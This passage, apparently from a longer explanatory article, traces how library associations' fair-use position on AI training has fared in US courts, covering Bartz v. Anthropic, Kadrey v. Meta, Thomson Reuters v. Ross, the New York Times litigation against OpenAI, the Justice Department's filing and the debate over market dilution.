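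A University of California faculty working group on AI had a similar concern, that open access lets private companies mine research for profit. UCOLASC (2026), the faculty committee on libraries and scholarly communication, replied that its members "deeply share" colleagues' concerns about AI, and that many authors wish they could keep their articles out of commercial training. But it said that no choice of licence or journal reliably prevents this, and that retreating from open access would only give control to publishers. Although its members are uneasy about companies, they didn't call for a narrower reading of fair use, and the committee still wants the university to insist that its scholars can use lawfully accessed material for mining and AI research.

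ARL's allies in Washington include the technology industry. Re:Create's members include both technology companies and library associations (Klosek and McColgan 2025). In February 2025, ARL briefed congressional staff alongside a vice president of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group (ARL 2025). The relationship is much older than generative AI. In 2007, LCA backed the same trade group's complaint to the Federal Trade Commission about copyright warnings that overstated owners' rights. That history makes it hard to argue that libraries took up fair use to please AI companies. The two sides' interests aren't identical, because a strong exception for nonprofit research would give libraries much of what they want and their commercial allies almost nothing.

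## How has the argument fared in court?

The Copyright Office took a position on commercial training in a May 2025 report, which advises Congress and does not bind judges. The Office declined to call training generally fair. It described a spectrum, with noncommercial research at the safer end. At the other end it put companies that use vast numbers of copyrighted works to make content that competes with those works, especially if they got the works illegally. The Office wrote that this "goes beyond established fair use boundaries". It also endorsed the theory of market dilution, under which large amounts of lawful AI output can harm authors.

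The Office therefore disagreed with the Library Copyright Alliance (LCA) about much of commercial AI. Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Office, alleged that President Trump tried to remove her because he disagreed with the report. Klosek and McColgan wrote that in September 2025 an appeals court ordered the administration to stop interfering with her work for the time being.

### Two rulings in June 2025

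Two federal judges in California were more sympathetic to LCA's view. In Bartz v. Anthropic, decided on 23 June 2025, three authors sued Anthropic over the books it used to develop its Claude models. Anthropic had bought and scanned some books and downloaded about seven million more from two pirate collections. It kept them in what Judge William Alsup called a central library and trained its models on selections from it.

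Alsup held that training was fair use and called it transformative, "spectacularly so". He also accepted as fair use the scanning of books Anthropic had bought. But he treated the pirated library as a separate use, did not accept it as fair, and left that claim for trial. Anthropic could not confirm which pirated books it had trained on, and seemed to be keeping the rest in case they became useful.

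Two days later, in Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled against 13 authors who had sued over the training of Meta's Llama models. He too found training highly transformative, but Meta won largely because the authors had shown no concrete harm to the market for their books. Chhabria thought other authors might do better. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026) notes that he said such copying will often be illegal.

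Both judges refused to count lost fees for training licences as market harm. This may be the most useful part of the rulings for libraries because, if other courts agree, publishers could not cite their own price lists as evidence of market harm in cases against universities.

Neither case tested LCA's concession that some output infringes, because both groups of authors sued only over training. At the Association of Research Libraries webinar that July, LCA's counsel, Jonathan Band, advised against getting too worked up about either decision. He expected the Supreme Court to settle the main questions eventually, and thought people would barely remember the cases' names in five or ten years.

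### LCA's briefs in Bartz and Ross

In January 2024, the Library Copyright Alliance (LCA) said it was involved in none of the AI lawsuits. On 7 August 2025, it joined Authors Alliance, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and Public Knowledge in filing the *Bartz v. Anthropic Amicus Brief*, which supported Anthropic's request to appeal. Anthropic wanted an appeals court to review Alsup's decision to let the three authors sue on behalf of nearly everyone with rights in the pirated books. The request did not concern fair use.

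Dave Hansen, the executive director of Authors Alliance, had explained the objection at the webinar. He said a thriller writer and two nonfiction authors could not speak for every academic in the class, because some academics rely on the same fair use argument as Anthropic. Finding all the copyright owners would also be hard. During the Google Books litigation, Google expected to spend about $34 million just to set up an organisation to find them. Damages could reach $150,000 per book, so Hansen predicted that Anthropic would settle rather than risk bankruptcy.

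Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and the deal received final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times. The payment was for pirated books, not for training. Hansen's point about academic authors is reasonable, but the immediate beneficiary of a win for LCA's side would have been Anthropic, which had downloaded millions of books from pirate sites.

LCA filed its next brief in a case about an AI tool for legal research. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database whose editors write short summaries of points of law, called headnotes. Ross Intelligence copied headnotes to train its tool. In February 2025 a trial judge ruled that this was not fair use, stressing that Ross had built the tool to compete with Westlaw.

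The Library Copyright Alliance's *Thomson Reuters and West v. Ross Amicus Brief*, which EFF led, asked the Third Circuit appeals court to reverse the ruling. The Internet Archive, Public Knowledge and Public.Resource.Org also signed it. The signers were mainly concerned about access to the law. Nobody can own judicial decisions, and they argued that copyright does not protect the headnotes either. If it does, they added, the headnotes' factual nature should favour fair use.

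The Third Circuit ruled against Ross on fair use on 29 September 2026 but distinguished its tool from generative AI, according to The Rio Times. The ruling therefore does not reject LCA's position on generative AI. It is still awkward for LCA, because a legal search tool is closer to Google Books than a chatbot is, and Ross lost even without showing anyone the headnotes. The trial judge's reasoning suggests that copying for a machine's use is not fair if the product competes directly with its source, an exception Sag also makes to his own rule.

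### The New York Times against OpenAI

The OpenAI litigation is a more direct test of LCA's argument. It combines about a dozen lawsuits before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. The plaintiffs include The New York Times, other newspapers, the digital publisher Ziff Davis and a group of book authors, including George R.R. Martin and Jodi Picoult, that wants to represent a wider class. In September 2026 each side asked Stein to decide the main questions without a trial. His ruling will be the first in the Second Circuit on training language models, as Sag points out, and the first anywhere on news publishers' claims.

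The Times accuses OpenAI and Microsoft of copying its articles to build products that compete with it and can reproduce its work. According to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026), the newspaper denies that training is transformative. It also says that Bartz and Kadrey don't apply, because the plaintiffs in those cases never showed that AI output competed with their books. OpenAI relies on both rulings and cites studies suggesting that ChatGPT's answers are not commercial substitutes for the Times's work. In the cases brought by authors, Microsoft (2026) argues that training is so transformative that the books' creative nature and the copying of them in full should carry little weight.

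The court has already rejected one of Ziff Davis's claims, that OpenAI broke a digital lock by ignoring Ziff Davis's robots.txt file. In 2023, LCA had pointed to this kind of notice to bots as a way to keep works out of training. The court found that such files are "merely requests" and don't effectively control access, according to Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*. An owner whose file a bot ignores therefore probably can't sue under the law on digital locks.

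### Verbatim output

LCA judges output separately from training, so its position on training could survive even if the Times proves that ChatGPT reproduced its articles. The harder issue for Stein is whether those reproductions also count against training. Microsoft says that memorisation does not make training any less transformative. The Times can respond that the court in the Google Books case approved copying whole books partly because Google strictly limited what the public could see.

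OpenAI and the New York Times also dispute how easily ChatGPT reproduces articles. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, OpenAI accuses the newspaper of manipulating prompts to "manufacture forced regurgitation". If so, the newspaper's examples would show what a determined user can extract rather than what readers ordinarily see.

Records of real conversations are better evidence of that than either side's prompts. By OpenAI's account, the Times first asked for 1.4 billion ChatGPT conversations and later for 20 million, saying it might find people using the chatbot to get around its paywall. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, lost, and provided the 20 million with identifying details removed or masked. LCA's advice that owners should sue over output therefore has a practical weakness. A large newspaper needed a federal lawsuit and a court order to look for copies of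 its articles, and few freelance writers could do the same.

### Pirated books

The authors suing OpenAI and Microsoft want Judge Stein to consider how the companies got the books as well as how they used them. In its motion, the Authors Guild (2026) argues that the companies copied the books when they first downloaded them and again during training. If Stein treats the download as a separate use, as Judge Alsup did, OpenAI could win on training and still owe damages for the downloads. The Copyright Alliance goes further, arguing that knowingly using pirated material should weigh heavily against fair use.

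Sag's brief to Stein rejects the idea that the download is a separate use. Sag would consider unlawful sources only under the fourth factor, market harm, and accepts that lawful access may matter there in some cases. For books that are for sale, this may not differ much in practice from Alsup's approach. A company that downloads a novel from a pirate site instead of buying it has cost someone a sale, whatever it does with the file. Chhabria was less troubled by the downloading than Alsup was, but thought Meta might have helped sustain piracy by uploading books through a file-sharing network.

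A ruling against using pirated sources would affect libraries less than a ruling against training itself, because a library that scans books it has bought would not need to defend where it got them. The poorly funded academic Band had in mind, who turns to a pirate site, would be in a worse position.

### The Justice Department's filing

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed on 1 September, urged Stein to find that training language models on copyrighted text is fair use. Like LCA, the department treated training separately from output. It argued that OpenAI copies articles to build an interactive model, while newspapers write them to inform or entertain readers. It also relied on the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in Google v. Oracle, which allowed Google to copy another company's code so that programmers could use familiar skills on a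 new platform.

Much of the filing concerns policy. The department argued that a ruling against OpenAI would weaken the United States in AI and threaten national security. It warned that licence fees would leave training to the largest technology companies and subsidise old media companies. Hansen and Band had made a similar argument about fees at the webinar, but they were also concerned about university researchers. The department took no position on whether licensing on this scale would be feasible.

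The law firm Revera notes in *US DOJ Backs OpenAI in Copyright Case* that the filing does not bind Stein. The department also used Chhabria's reasoning selectively, quoting his view that training is highly transformative but rejecting his view of market dilution. Its claim that a model and a newspaper have different purposes is more convincing when the model edits emails than when it answers questions about the news.

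Still, the filing puts the federal government behind LCA's argument. Band had told the webinar that the administration's position would influence the courts, and that no judge would want to be responsible for destroying a sector of the economy. This prediction about judges' behavior doesn't show that training meets the four-factor test.

### Is market dilution a real harm?

At least 44 of the 56 amicus briefs in the OpenAI litigation address market dilution, according to Kang. Chhabria developed the theory in Kadrey, though it had no effect on the result. His example was a reader who buys a romance novel written by a model instead of one written by a person. Even if the model's novel copies nothing, the human author has lost a sale. To measure the harm, Chhabria would compare the present market with one in which language models exist but nobody trained them on copyrighted books. He thought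 famous authors would probably be safe and newcomers were more at risk.

The wording of the Copyright Act gives the theory some support. The fourth factor is the effect of the use on "the potential market for or value of the copyrighted work", and the Act does not say that the harm must come from a similar work. Because the authors' claim concerns the copies that developers make for training, the authors don't have to show that the model's novels resemble theirs before a court considers lost sales. Unions representing writers and actors quoted an early OpenAI employee who expected genre authors to worry "about us substituting for them on Amazon".

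Opponents reply that copyright has never protected authors from new books that copy nothing. Alsup compared the authors' complaint to objecting that schools teach children to write well. Authors Alliance calls market dilution "ordinary competition", and EFF argues that Julia Quinn, who wrote the *Bridgerton* novels, has no right to keep rival romances off the market. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (2026) reported that the Justice Department also rejected the theory as "deeply flawed".

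Yuanxiao Xu of Authors Alliance raised several practical objections at the ARL webinar. Many people put a good deal of effort into books they write with AI, so treating those books as machine output flooding the market would penalise human authors too. A developer might have to train a second model on public domain works to provide Chhabria's comparison. Authors would need to hire economists at around $1,000 an hour to prove their losses, which would favour already successful authors.

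Some of Xu's other criticisms are weaker. Xu said that Chhabria's approach would make developers prove that their models will never reduce an author's sales, but Meta won without proving this. Xu also wondered whether the theory would count against public libraries, since they too may reduce book sales. But a library that lends a printed book does not copy it, so it does not need fair use.

Causation is a bigger problem for the authors. If a developer had left one romance novelist's books out of the training data, the model would still write romances and she would lose the same sales. Sag argues that individual rights are a poor fit for such collective harms. The authors have a good reply, because the Supreme Court has told judges to consider what would happen if copying like the defendant's became widespread. A court can therefore look at the training of models on romance novels in general,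 but it would still need evidence that authors lose sales because of that copying, rather than because language models exist.

The plaintiffs lost some of their evidence in October 2026, when Stein struck a study suggesting that AI books were displacing human-written ones. OpenAI had accused the study's author of failing to disclose a conflict of interest over funding. Albanese (2026) reported in *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI* that the author denies any conflict, but that the plaintiffs did not oppose OpenAI's motion. The Times may depend less on market dilution than the novelists do, since it can try to show that people read ChatGPT's answers in place of particular articles. It would still have to deal with the rule that copyright does not protect the facts in a news story.

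### The libraries back OpenAI

ARL and the American Library Association joined an amicus brief "in favor of fair use" on 30 October 2026. ARL said the case is among the first AI copyright cases to reach this stage and is likely to influence dozens of others. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) lists the brief among those backing OpenAI and Microsoft, and also links it to the Consumer Technology Association, an industry trade group. OpenAI published excerpts from 20 supporting filings on 30 October, according to *OpenAI Touts Briefs Backing Fair Use for AI Training* (Esfandiari, 2026). OpenAI named librarians among its supporters, and had similarly cited library associations in 2024.

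The libraries could have defended fair use without taking OpenAI's side. Sag and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, filed briefs in support of neither party. By supporting the defendants, the libraries lent their reputation to companies accused of using pirated books and reproducing articles.

On 6 November Stein accepted all 56 amicus briefs, of which 29 supported the plaintiffs, 19 the defendants and eight neither side. The count doesn't predict the outcome well, since some briefs were filed for one person and others for several large organisations. As of late November 2026, Stein had not ruled on fair use. The losing side can appeal to the Second Circuit, which decided the HathiTrust and Google Books cases.
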